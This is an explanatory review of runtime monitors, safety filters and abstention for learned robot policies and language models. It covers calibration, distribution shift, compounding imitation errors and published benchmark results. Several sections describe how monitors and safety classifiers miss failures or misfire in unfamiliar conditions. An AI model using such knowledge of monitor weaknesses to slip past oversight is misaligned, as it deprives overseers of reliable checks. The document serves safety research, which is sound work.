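# Why safety interventions concentrate in unfamiliar situations, and what an AI system should do next

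## Monitors, unfamiliar situations and fallbacks

Runtime monitoring means checking an AI system while it works. It matters most for systems built on machine learning, because they learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, and no set of examples covers everything they will later meet. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021), a survey of the practice in robot vision, points out that nobody supplies correct answers against which to check a robot's outputs once it is deployed, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs. If the signs are bad, the robot can hand control to a less capable but safe system or to a human operator, or enter a fail-safe mode.

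### The loop, on a delivery drone

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes an imagined drone that delivers parcels in a city. A perception module uses sensor observations to estimate where the drone is and what surrounds it, a prediction module estimates how other drones and people will move, a planner decides what to do, and low-level controllers drive the propellers. This loop repeats with each new observation. Several of the modules are neural networks. Together, the learned parts make up the drone's policy, which is the learned component that turns a system's observations into actions. In the paper's second example, a household robot arm, the policy is a single network that maps observations directly to movements.

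A monitor runs alongside the policy. It might cover the drone's object detector, the network that finds obstacles in the camera images. For every image, the monitor computes a score that should be high when the detector's output is unreliable. Some scores measure how far the current observation lies from the training data. Others, such as those Agia (2026) develops in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, detect inconsistency in the policy's behaviour or a lack of progress on the task. Before the drone flies, its engineers set a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses it.

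An alarm prevents nothing by itself. Detection averts harm only if a timely and feasible intervention follows, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, put it, an intervention being whatever changes in the system's behaviour because of the alarm. Usually the system adopts a fallback, a behaviour that takes the place of the normal one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two for the drone: it can land, or it can keep flying safely in a degraded state. They also see the catch. A drone with limited sensing might land on a busy road, so someone has to check that the fallback adds no hazard of its own. (Automated driving calls the stable stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition.)

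Monitors make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the drone would have delivered its parcel without trouble, and the false-alarm rate is the share of such trouble-free cases that trigger an alarm. A missed failure occurs when the detector overlooks a tree and the score stays low. Researchers usually count both over whole runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) counts a successful run as a false alarm if the score exceeds the threshold at any point, and a failed run as detected if the score exceeds it at or after the onset of the failure. Such a detection can still come too late to help. Sinha and colleagues note that at high speed, missing one obstacle in one image can make a collision unavoidable.

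A safety filter works on individual actions. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) defines it as an automatic mechanism that tracks a system's state and modifies an intended action when it detects a safety risk. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) divide it into three parts: a monitor that scores each proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a safe alternative, and an intervention scheme that determines which action the system takes. In their version, the system takes the proposed action if its safety score is above zero and the fallback action otherwise. If the drone's planner outputs a speed at which the drone could no longer stop short of a wall, the filter brakes.

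But the filter works only if it has the wall's location. Sinha and colleagues observe that many existing filters are designed for settings with known dynamics and a known state. Such a filter fails if the object detector misses the wall, so a monitor is used to catch the detector's errors. According to *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), existing filters always treat the learned component as untrusted and continually check its output against that of a backup that uses no machine learning. By contrast, a fallback that depends on a monitor takes over only after an alarm.

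### Setting the threshold

Every threshold trades one kind of error against the other. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains that if a filter's threshold for flagging unfamiliar transitions is too strict, it flags familiar cases and makes the system overcautious, and if it is too loose, it lets unfamiliar cases through. Engineers would like to set the threshold using many examples of both success and failure, but failures are harder to collect because even a simple task can go wrong in many ways. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) watched a single policy try to put a square nut on a peg, and the nut slipped out early, slipped out late, landed at various tilts or never left the table. Since nobody can collect examples of everything that might go wrong, a common method sets the threshold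 using only successful runs.

The recipe is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning scores into thresholds with a known error rate. The engineers take *n* successful runs, note the highest score in each, and choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, α. Then they sort the *n* scores from low to high and use the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. The surgical-robot study used 19 runs and an α of 0.05. The position was therefore 20 × 0.95 = 19, which made the threshold the highest score in any of the 19 runs.

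If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the 19, it is as likely as any of them to have the highest score of the twenty. Its chance of exceeding the threshold is therefore at most one in twenty, or 5%. This holds whatever the score measures, so the recipe fits almost any monitor. The 5% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs, and the true rate for an unlucky set of 19 can be well above it.

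That calculation doesn't involve failures. A monitor that used random numbers as its score would still raise false alarms in about 5% of successful runs, but it would catch only about 5% of failures. How many failures a real monitor catches depends on how well its score separates failures from successes, and measuring that requires testing the monitor on failures.

The new run also has to come from the same conditions as the old ones. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot policies that take instructions in words, states that its guarantee covers only successful runs in familiar conditions. Its experiments use the same threshold on altered tasks, so the false-alarm rate there has to be measured. Less dramatic changes can matter too. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*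 (2026) lists changes in the environment or in an operator's behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons why the guarantee does not strictly hold once a robot is in use.

A monitor's measured false-alarm rate can differ from the rate it was set for. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on simulated robot arms. A simple monitor that counts the time since the arm last made noticeable progress had a rate of about 7% on new runs of the same tasks. Another monitor, which reads the policy's internal activations, had a rate of 26.5% on tasks it had not been fitted to.

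Xu and colleagues saw a larger gap on real hardware. Their two-armed robot had learned to fold a towel that starts out flat. When they crumpled the towel and laid an unfamiliar blue spatula next to it, the robot still folded the towel in 58% of 50 runs. But with thresholds from familiar runs, most of the scoring methods they compared did worse across the altered settings, and at times a monitor flagged nearly every success as a failure. They partly defend the monitors because many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. In simulation, where the camera shifted up 10 centimetres mid-run, thresholds from familiar runs worked well. So a threshold from normal operation can work in other conditions, but nobody knows whether it will until someone tests it on runs from those conditions, which the designers may not have foreseen.

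### Shifted data and the limits of a model

Distribution shift is a change between the conditions of training and those of use. An out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, state is a situation that differs from those in the training data. Sinha and colleagues remark that the field has no agreed precise definition, and how much a situation has to differ is not settled. The kinds of shift are easier to define, using *x* for an input, such as a camera image, *y* for the correct answer, such as "pedestrian", and *p* for the probability of each.

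In covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. Engineers train the drone's vision on daytime images and then fly the drone at night. The images look different, but the correct label for a tree is still "tree".

In label shift, *p*(*y*) changes while *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. For example, the company might take its pedestrian detector to a country with more pedestrians. They look much the same as before, but because the detector was trained where pedestrians were rare, it will be too likely to predict that no pedestrian is present.

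Concept shift changes *p*(*y* | *x*), so the same input now calls for a different answer. As the drone's motors wear out, for example, the same command produces a weaker movement, and a learned model of the drone's flight becomes dangerously inaccurate. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift for any learned model, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers. Sinha and colleagues note that methods for detecting odd inputs and estimating a model's uncertainty generally apply only to covariate shift. When the motors wear out, every input may still look familiar, so a monitor that compares inputs with the training data can miss the change.

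The system itself causes some shifts. Suppose the company collects data with a slow, cautious drone and uses the data to build a model of how other aircraft react to it. If the drone later relies on that model to fly aggressively, the other aircraft will react in ways that don't appear in the data.

Distribution shift describes populations of data. Sinha and colleagues also consider what they call functional uncertainty, the limits of what one particular model, trained on a finite set of examples, can do. It concerns whether a detector's output on a particular image deserves trust. A drone's detector may cope well with a street it has never flown over, yet fail, even without any shift, on an obstacle that appeared only twice in a million training images. Shift makes the drone more likely to leave its model's domain of competence, but detecting shift is not enough to tell whether it has. Ferreira,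 Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, conclude that monitors should target wrong predictions rather than novelty as such. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) takes this approach by adding a second stage that discards harmless anomalies.

Competence also depends on how the output is used. A drone will probably be unharmed if its detector misses an unknown species of bird far away, but it may crash if the detector misses a nearby tree.

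### Two questions and five answers

Monitors and filters tend to intervene when a system encounters situations unlike those in its training and testing, which are also the situations its designers prepared for least.

Researchers have put far more work into raising alarms than into deciding what a system should do after one. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors for machine learning end with a basic flag and do not investigate what follows it. Pandya and colleagues make a similar point about guardrails for language models, which typically detect unsafe outputs without prescribing a recovery. Yet a robot must always choose some action, as Sinha and colleagues observe, even when its monitor indicates that its policy cannot handle the situation. For a drone, hovering in place is also an action.

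The proposals come down to five.

1. The system can stop, or decline to answer: the drone lands, the household arm leaves an unfamiliar object alone, the language model refuses.
2. It can ask for help, which in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) means recognising a hazardous or unknown situation and deferring to a person, though a stronger AI system could fill the same role.
3. It can switch to a backup controller that does without the suspect component, or go back to familiar ground, as in *RoboRecover* (2026), where a robot returns to an earlier state with less accumulated deviation.
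4. It can reason about the situation, typically with a language model that interprets what is going on and selects a response.
5. It can carry on with its normal policy unless intervening is worth the cost, a comparison that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues make explicit by estimating what each available response would achieve from the same state.

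## Why alarms concentrate in unfamiliar states

As an invented example, suppose a delivery drone passes through 10,000 situations, 200 of them (2%) unfamiliar. Its monitor raises an alarm in 30% of the unfamiliar situations and 1% of the familiar ones. That makes 60 alarms in unfamiliar situations and 98 in familiar ones, so 2% of the situations produce about 38% of the alarms. Most alarms still occur in familiar situations because there are far more of them, but an unfamiliar situation is 30 times as likely to trigger one.

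The 38% doesn't measure how many of the alarms are right or whether acting on them would help. Suppose the drone would really have failed in 60 of the 200 unfamiliar situations. The monitor's 60 alarms could fall on exactly those, or they could all fall among the 140 situations that the drone would have handled. The figure would be 38% either way, even though the monitor would be perfect in unfamiliar conditions in the first case and useless in them in the second.

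At least five mechanisms can concentrate alarms in unfamiliar states. The monitor may measure novelty directly. The policy may make more errors in states unlike its training data. The monitor's output may become unreliable in unfamiliar states. A safety filter may have kept certain states out of the training data. The designers may have written a rule that stops the system in conditions they hadn't tested. Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, and how strongly an alarm indicates danger depends on which ones are involved.

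### Monitors that measure novelty

Some monitors compute how unusual an observation is, so their alarms necessarily concentrate in unfamiliar states. A common example is random network distillation, which trains one neural network to reproduce the outputs of another, whose random weights never change, on data from successful runs. The two networks' outputs then match closely on observations similar to that data and differ more on others. The size of the difference is the novelty score. This score doesn't measure the chance of failure, so repainting a warehouse floor may raise it even though a robot grips a box as well as before.

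If this is the mechanism, alarms should become more frequent with distance from the training data, even when the policy succeeds. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. They trained a policy for two simulated mobile robots that close a box, then changed the scale and dimensions of the objects beyond anything in the demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 91% of familiar runs and 41% of altered ones. They set each monitor's alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores from 50 successful familiar runs. Three of the monitors compared embeddings, which are a neural network's numerical summaries of an observation, with those from the 50 runs. These three raised an alarm in 2–5% of successful runs in familiar conditions and in every successful run in altered conditions.

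The same experiment included STAC, the half of a system named Sentinel that measures the consistency of the policy's plans instead. The policy plans several steps ahead and replans before the old plan runs out, so consecutive plans overlap. STAC compares the overlapping parts and adds up the differences over the run. A robot whose plans switch between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right gets a high score, even in an ordinary scene. STAC raised no alarm in 94% of successful runs in familiar conditions and 93% of those in altered conditions, and it caught 99% of the failures in altered conditions.

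Those figures give rough alarm rates. Between the familiar and the altered runs, the true failure rate rose from 9% to 59%, and STAC's alarm rate rose from about 14% to 61%. The alarm rate of a novelty monitor built on CLIP, a general-purpose image network, rose from about 14% to 100%. Both monitors' alarms therefore concentrated in the altered runs, but only about 5% of STAC's alarms there were false, compared with 41% of the novelty monitor's.

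Novelty monitors sometimes do better. In another task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, an embedding monitor performed strongly. Agia and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar states happening to coincide with failures in that task.

### Policies that err away from their data

A good reason for alarms to concentrate in unfamiliar states is that policies fail more often there. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) changed the sizes and positions of objects in three simulated tasks. Success fell from 89% to 57% in sorting blocks, from 60% to 36% in stacking them and from 40% to 29% in pushing the T-shaped block. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) cites success rates of 80–90% on training tasks and 30–60% on new ones for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and instructions in words.

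Scarce data explains part of this. Another reason is that a policy's actions determine what it observes next. Many robot policies learn by imitation, copying an expert's demonstrations. For example, a good driver keeps the car near the middle of its lane, so that is what the demonstrations show. If a policy that learned to steer from them drifts towards the kerb, it gets observations that the demonstrations barely cover, is more likely to make another mistake, and may drift further.

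Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how costly this can become. Let a task last *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's error rate on the states that the expert visits. Write *J* for the expected total cost of a run. Their result, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it, is

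*J*(policy) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε.

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the extra loss is at most 100² × 0.001 = 10. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

The hundredfold difference comes from mistakes that the policy cannot undo. The error rate of 0.001 holds only on states the expert visits, and in the worst case every step after the first mistake goes wrong as well. A first mistake on step 1 then makes 100 steps wrong, one on step 2 makes 99 wrong, and so on down to 1. Those numbers add up to 5,050, and multiplying by 0.001 gives about 5 expected mistakes. That is half the bound, and like the bound it roughly quadruples when the task is twice as long. Ross and colleagues point to worked examples in which the number of extra mistakes grows with the square of the task's length.

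Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Like ordinary imitation, it starts by training a policy on the expert's demonstrations. Then the policy runs, and the expert gives the correct action for each state it reaches, including states the expert would never have got into. DAgger adds these examples to the dataset, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. In the paper's experiments, which included steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

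For a policy trained this way, the bound on the extra cost becomes *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With *u* = 1, an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.1 instead of 10.

That improvement has two conditions. First, the learned policy must achieve the 0.001 error rate on the states it visits itself, which is harder than achieving it on the expert's runs because some of the policy's states are unusual. Second, *u* must be small. It stays about the same however long the task is if the expert can get the car back to the middle of the lane within a few steps, but if one wrong action puts the car in a ditch, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound goes back to 10. DAgger therefore helps most when the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes.

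A later paper, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), found that when a policy learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, the gap between it and the expert doesn't have to grow with the square of task length. Growth can drop to linear if training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and that the policy applies one rule at every step and could in principle match the expert. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap, measured on a normalised scale, didn't widen as the task got longer.

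In the worst case, errors compound faster for robots, which choose continuous actions such as an exact joint velocity. Simchowitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially with task length even when the physical system is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that the milder results don't carry over because they require the policy to match the expert in a statistical sense that is not feasible with continuous actions. These are worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues also found that expert data with good coverage of the possible states avoids the problem. In all of these results the policy depends on its data, but the speed at which errors compound varies a lot with the setting.

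Because errors compound, unfamiliarity can be a result of error as well as a cause. When a robot knocks over a cup halfway through a routine task, the next image is unfamiliar because something has already gone wrong. A novelty alarm at that moment is correct, but it may come too late to help.

If policy errors alone explained the pattern, alarms would become more frequent farther from the training data only because failures do. Equally dangerous situations would then trigger alarms at the same rate whether they were near the training data or far from it.

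### Do scores rise before failures?

Römer and colleagues built a monitor, FIPER, that measures both novelty and uncertainty. It scores novelty by applying random network distillation to the policy's embeddings. It scores uncertainty by sampling a batch of action sequences from the policy and measuring their entropy, which is low when the samples fall into a few clear groups and high when they scatter. If a robot could grasp a cup from the left or the right, the samples would form two clear groups and have low entropy, even though the two movements are very different. FIPER adds up each score over a recent time window and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds.

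They tested it on five tasks, three simulated and two on real robots, and set the thresholds using 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one. In one of the real tasks, the robot had to fold a rope into a pretzel shape. Rotating the rope about its own axis changed how it bent, but the camera images didn't show this until the robot had put one end down and the rope sprang back.

To test whether the scores rose with failure or only with unfamiliarity, they divided runs into familiar successes, unfamiliar successes, familiar failures and unfamiliar failures. On average, both scores were clearly higher in familiar failures than in unfamiliar successes, so they carry information about failure beyond unfamiliarity.

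The combination is less impressive as a working alarm. FIPER caught 91% of failures, on average about 30% of the way through the maximum run length, but it also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. When only one of the two scores had to cross the same kind of threshold, it caught every failure but raised a false alarm in 95% of successful runs. These figures probably overstate performance somewhat, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's time window and threshold type using its results on the same five tasks.

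A retest from October 2026 suggests that the link between novelty and failure depends heavily on the policy. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated manipulation tasks. It scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. With the policy π0, the novelty score LogpZO reached 86%, about as good as SAFE, a classifier trained on examples of failure. With another policy, OpenVLA, LogpZO reached 53% on the same tasks.

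Catching a failure at some point in a run is also easier than predicting it. With OpenVLA, FIPER had the best balanced accuracy in the comparison, at 81%, but on average it detected failures 81% of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as 100%. Liu and colleagues try to detect failures earlier by predicting the outcome of a proposed action and scoring it before the robot moves. Combined with a detector for the current image, this method lowered the average detection point to 33% of the way through, with a balanced accuracy of 77%.

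### Monitors that extrapolate

A monitor fitted to data may give scores that are too high or too low in situations unlike that data, so false alarms and missed failures can both become more common.

Experiments on new tasks isolate this effect fairly well. SAFE is a small neural network that reads a robot policy's internal activations and outputs a failure score. Gu and colleagues trained it on successful and failed runs of some tasks and tested it on others. In LIBERO-10, they held out three of the ten tasks at random. The policies had already been fine-tuned on the LIBERO benchmark, so the held-out tasks were much newer to the monitor than to the policies. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Progress Probes P²*. They fine-tuned the policy on six tasks and tried all 20 ways of holding out three. If a monitor gets worse in such a test, the policy's unfamiliarity with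 the task is unlikely to be the reason.

The table compares monitors' results on tasks included in their training with their results on held-out tasks. Two of the studies use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, as it does for balanced accuracy. The third study, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested several policies.

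| Study | Monitor | Measure | Tasks in training | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, average of four settings | Novelty (Mahalanobis distance) | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| | SAFE classifier | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, simulation | Novelty (random network distillation) | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| | SAFE classifier | AUROC | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| | Progress probe | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.90 |
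| Park and colleagues, OpenVLA policy | Novelty (Mahalanobis distance) | Balanced accuracy | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| | SAFE classifier | Balanced accuracy | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Park and colleagues, π0.5 policy | Novelty (nearest neighbour) | Balanced accuracy | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| | SAFE classifier | Balanced accuracy | 0.79 | 0.64 |

In most of these comparisons, performance drops much more on new tasks for novelty scores than for monitors that detect signs of failure in the policy's activations. It hardly drops at all for the progress probe, a linear formula that estimates from the activations how much of the task remains and raises an alarm when the robot falls behind the usual schedule. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the probe works on new tasks because the policy represents progress in much the same way in every task. The last two rows, which use the π0.5 policy on a different benchmark, don't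 fit this pattern. There, the nearest-neighbour novelty score did better on new tasks than on old ones, and SAFE did much worse.

Neither measure shows how often a monitor raises an alarm. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if every score on a new task doubled, even though a fixed threshold would then produce many false alarms. Fewer studies directly measure false alarms on new tasks, but in the one by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, an activation monitor far exceeded its target false-alarm rate.

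The alarm rate doesn't always rise in unfamiliar conditions, either. Agia and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, check video of the box-closing robots for lack of progress. When they altered the objects, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate fell from 11% to 5%, but the share of failures it caught also fell, from 100% to 69%. The 100% comes from familiar runs, where failures were rare, so the true drop may be smaller. Even so, this monitor did not err on the side of caution in unfamiliar conditions.

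Safety classifiers for language models can have the same problem. A classifier trained mostly on short English prompts has to extrapolate when it gets a prompt in Swahili, on a new topic or inside a very long document. Some of these classifiers are activation probes, small models that read a language model's internal activations. Researchers use them to tell truthful answers from invented ones, and Gu and colleagues modelled SAFE on that work.

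The robot results suggest that a probe will keep working in new conditions if it has learned a general sign of trouble, and will fail if it has learned incidental features of its training examples. They don't show which of these a given text classifier has learned, and the classifier's alarm rate doesn't either. If it flags Swahili prompts twice as often as English ones, it may be reacting to the language itself, or more of the Swahili prompts may be harmful. If it flags them half as often, it may be missing harmful ones. Finding out requires labeling a sample of prompts in each language and counting both false alarms and missed harmful prompts.

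Methods borrowed from language models can also fail to transfer at all. Gu and colleagues tried several scores based on the probability a policy gave its own outputs, a standard way to estimate a language model's uncertainty. Even on tasks in the monitors' training set, these scores averaged an AUROC of only 0.48–0.56.

### Filters and written limits

A safety filter can help create the unfamiliar states in which it intervenes. Suppose a filter brakes a company's drone whenever it comes within five metres of a wall. The company's flight records then contain almost no flying close to walls, and the next policy learns from those records. If a gust pushes the new drone towards a wall, the policy has almost no data on how to respond. The filter is right to step in, but the policy needs the help partly because earlier interventions kept such states out of its training data.

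This conflicts with DAgger, which works because the policy reaches bad states and the expert shows it how to recover. If the filter is on while the company collects data, the dataset will lack those examples. More ordinary flights won't help, since they leave out the same states. Simulated flights close to walls would help, as would real ones flown by an expert. None of the experiments described so far tests this mechanism directly, but the finding by Simchowitz and colleagues that broad expert data prevents compounding errors supports it indirectly.

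Designers also set explicit limits. If a company has tested its drone in winds of up to 10 metres per second, it may sensibly program the drone to land in anything stronger, because it has no evidence about those winds. The alarm then marks where the testing ended. The danger may hardly differ between 9.9 and 10.1 metres per second, or it may have begun to rise at 8. The rule makes the alarm rate jump at the limit instead of climbing gradually. If the company tests in stronger winds and raises the limit, the jump moves too, even if the drone's policy stays the same.

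### Telling the mechanisms apart

A study could separate most of these mechanisms by comparing alarm rates among states that are equally dangerous but lie at different distances from the training data. A state's danger is the probability that the policy fails from there if nobody intervenes. In simulation, researchers can estimate it by starting the policy many times from the same state, recording the alarms without acting on them, and counting the failures.

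| Mechanism | Alarm rate as distance grows, danger fixed | What else would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor measures novelty | Rises | Alarms increase even in runs that succeed easily |
| The policy errs more | Stays level | Alarms become rarer once the policy trains on the new states |
| The monitor extrapolates | Rises or falls | Refitting the monitor alone removes the change |
| A filter shaped the training data | Stays level | Only data from the blocked states makes alarms rarer |
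| Designers wrote a limit | Jumps at the limit | The jump moves when the rule changes |

None of the robot studies runs this full test. The studies by Agia et al. and Römer et al. come closest, because they compare familiar and unfamiliar runs that had the same outcome. But they use only two levels of familiarity, and success is a rough sign of low danger, because a run with a 40% chance of failing and a run with a 1% chance both count as successes if they end well. In the box-closing experiment, the altered runs that succeeded may have been closer to failing than the familiar ones. That could explain a few extra alarms, but hardly an alarm in every such run, since by STAC's measure the robots' plans were about as consistent as usual in 93% of them. So novelty itself explains most of the false alarms, at least for the embedding monitors in that experiment.

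The full test would also need a measure of distance that the monitor doesn't already use. Otherwise a novelty score would rise with distance by definition, and the result wouldn't explain why alarms concentrate in unfamiliar states.

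## Stop, or decline to answer

An alarm usually indicates that a system's judgement may be wrong, but not what would be right. Most responses need something else as well, such as a person who is free to help, a backup that works or a correct reading of the situation. Declining needs only the alarm, and it tends to keep options open. If a travel assistant wrongly leaves a flight booked, the customer can usually cancel it later, but if it wrongly cancels the flight, the seat may be gone. Because a missed task usually does less harm than a wrong action, a system should decline to act when it cannot trust its judgement.

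Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 milligrams of a steroid per kilogram and asks a language model how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The right dose is 50 milligrams for a 10-kilogram dog and 150 for a 30-kilogram one. Any single figure is a guess, and a model that declines to guess loses the owner a few seconds. (A robot or car that stops can create a new hazard, so the argument is strongest for answers and for actions that can wait.)

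### Chow's rule

How sure should a system be before it answers? Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost 1 and an abstention cost *c*. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. Answering is therefore no worse than abstaining when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, or

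*p* ≥ 1 − *c*.

If *c* = 0.2, an error is five times as bad as an abstention, and the system should answer when it is at least 80% likely to be right. At 90%, the average penalty for answering is 0.1, compared with 0.2 for abstaining. At 70%, the average penalty for answering rises to 0.3, so the system should abstain. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two penalties. If a wrong act is 50 times as bad as a missed task, *c* is 0.02 and the threshold is 98%.

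The rule uses the true chance of being right, but a real system has only an estimate. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of its answers to 100 unfamiliar questions, and 60 of them are right. Since 90% is above the 80% bar, it answers them all. If its confidence were accurate, the expected total penalty would be 10. The actual penalty is 40, twice the penalty of 20 for abstaining on every question.

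It can also be hard to assign a numerical penalty to an abstention. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes two alternatives that don't require one. Designers can set a maximum error rate and have the system answer as many cases as possible, or set the share of cases it must answer and minimize the error rate.

### Risk and coverage

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give the two quantities exact definitions. A selective classifier has two parts, a classifier *f* and a selection function *g*, where *g*(*x*) is 1 if the system answers case *x* and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average of *g*, which is the share of cases answered. Risk is the average loss on the answered cases:

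risk = average of [loss × *g*(*x*)] ÷ coverage.

If a system answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 6 of them wrong, its coverage is 60% and its risk is 10%. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. Neither number means much alone, because a system that answers one easy question in a thousand can have almost no risk.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked how to reduce the risk to zero. They assumed that the data contains no noise and that the correct rule belongs to a known family of candidates. Under those assumptions, the best strategy is to abstain wherever the candidates that fit the training data disagree. For example, suppose a drone company knows its drone crashes above some fixed wind speed. Every test flight in winds up to 8 metres per second went well, and every one at 12 or more ended in a crash. Any cutoff between 8 and 12 fits those results, so a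 drone that refuses to fly in that range, or in stronger winds, will never crash because of wind.

Such caution can make a system decline only a few cases or all of them. With a finite number of candidate rules, the share of cases it must decline shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, this is not guaranteed. For linear classifiers, which separate cases with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution of cases on which any learner that guarantees zero error must decline every case.

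Under their assumptions, the system still makes no errors in unfamiliar conditions, because it answers only where all the remaining candidates agree. Its coverage can drop, though. If the company takes its drone to a coast where the wind is usually between 8 and 12 metres per second, the drone will be safe but will spend most days on the ground.

### When familiar and unfamiliar questions arrive together

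Most real systems can't list every rule that fits their data, so they decline to answer when a confidence score falls below a threshold. The obvious objection is that confidence is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where abstention matters most. Kamath, Jia and Liang measured this problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) using BERT, a language model tiny by today's standards. They trained it on SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are phrases in an accompanying passage, and tested it on 4,000 new SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, some of which used news articles or web snippets.

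The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18–48% of those in the other datasets. Declining every unfamiliar question would have discarded many correct answers, but the model's probabilities were a poor guide to which ones to keep. When it gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. With *c* = 0.2, it should answer the SQuAD question and decline the unfamiliar one, but because both answers have the same probability, any threshold would accept both or reject both.

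Kamath and colleagues' remedy was a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether the first model's answer is right. The calibrator was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its only inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the first model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a third dataset, which represented the unfamiliar questions a developer can foresee. Its training data included no questions from the unfamiliar dataset used in the test. The results are averages over all 20 pairings of a foreseen and an unforeseen dataset.

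| How the system decides what to answer | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and foreseen questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect choice of questions | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, the best calibrator let the model answer about 630 more of the 8,000 questions than its own probabilities did. So designers can partly correct bad confidence, even for a kind of question they didn't foresee. But the calibrator gained most when its extra training data resembled the test data, and no other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Much of the difficulty came from mixing questions from different sources. When all the questions came from a single source, familiar or not, the calibrator did barely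 better than the model's own probabilities.

### Uneven effects across groups

A single threshold can also serve some people much worse than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies five datasets on which models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. In one, the task is to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, from chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have received treatment yet.

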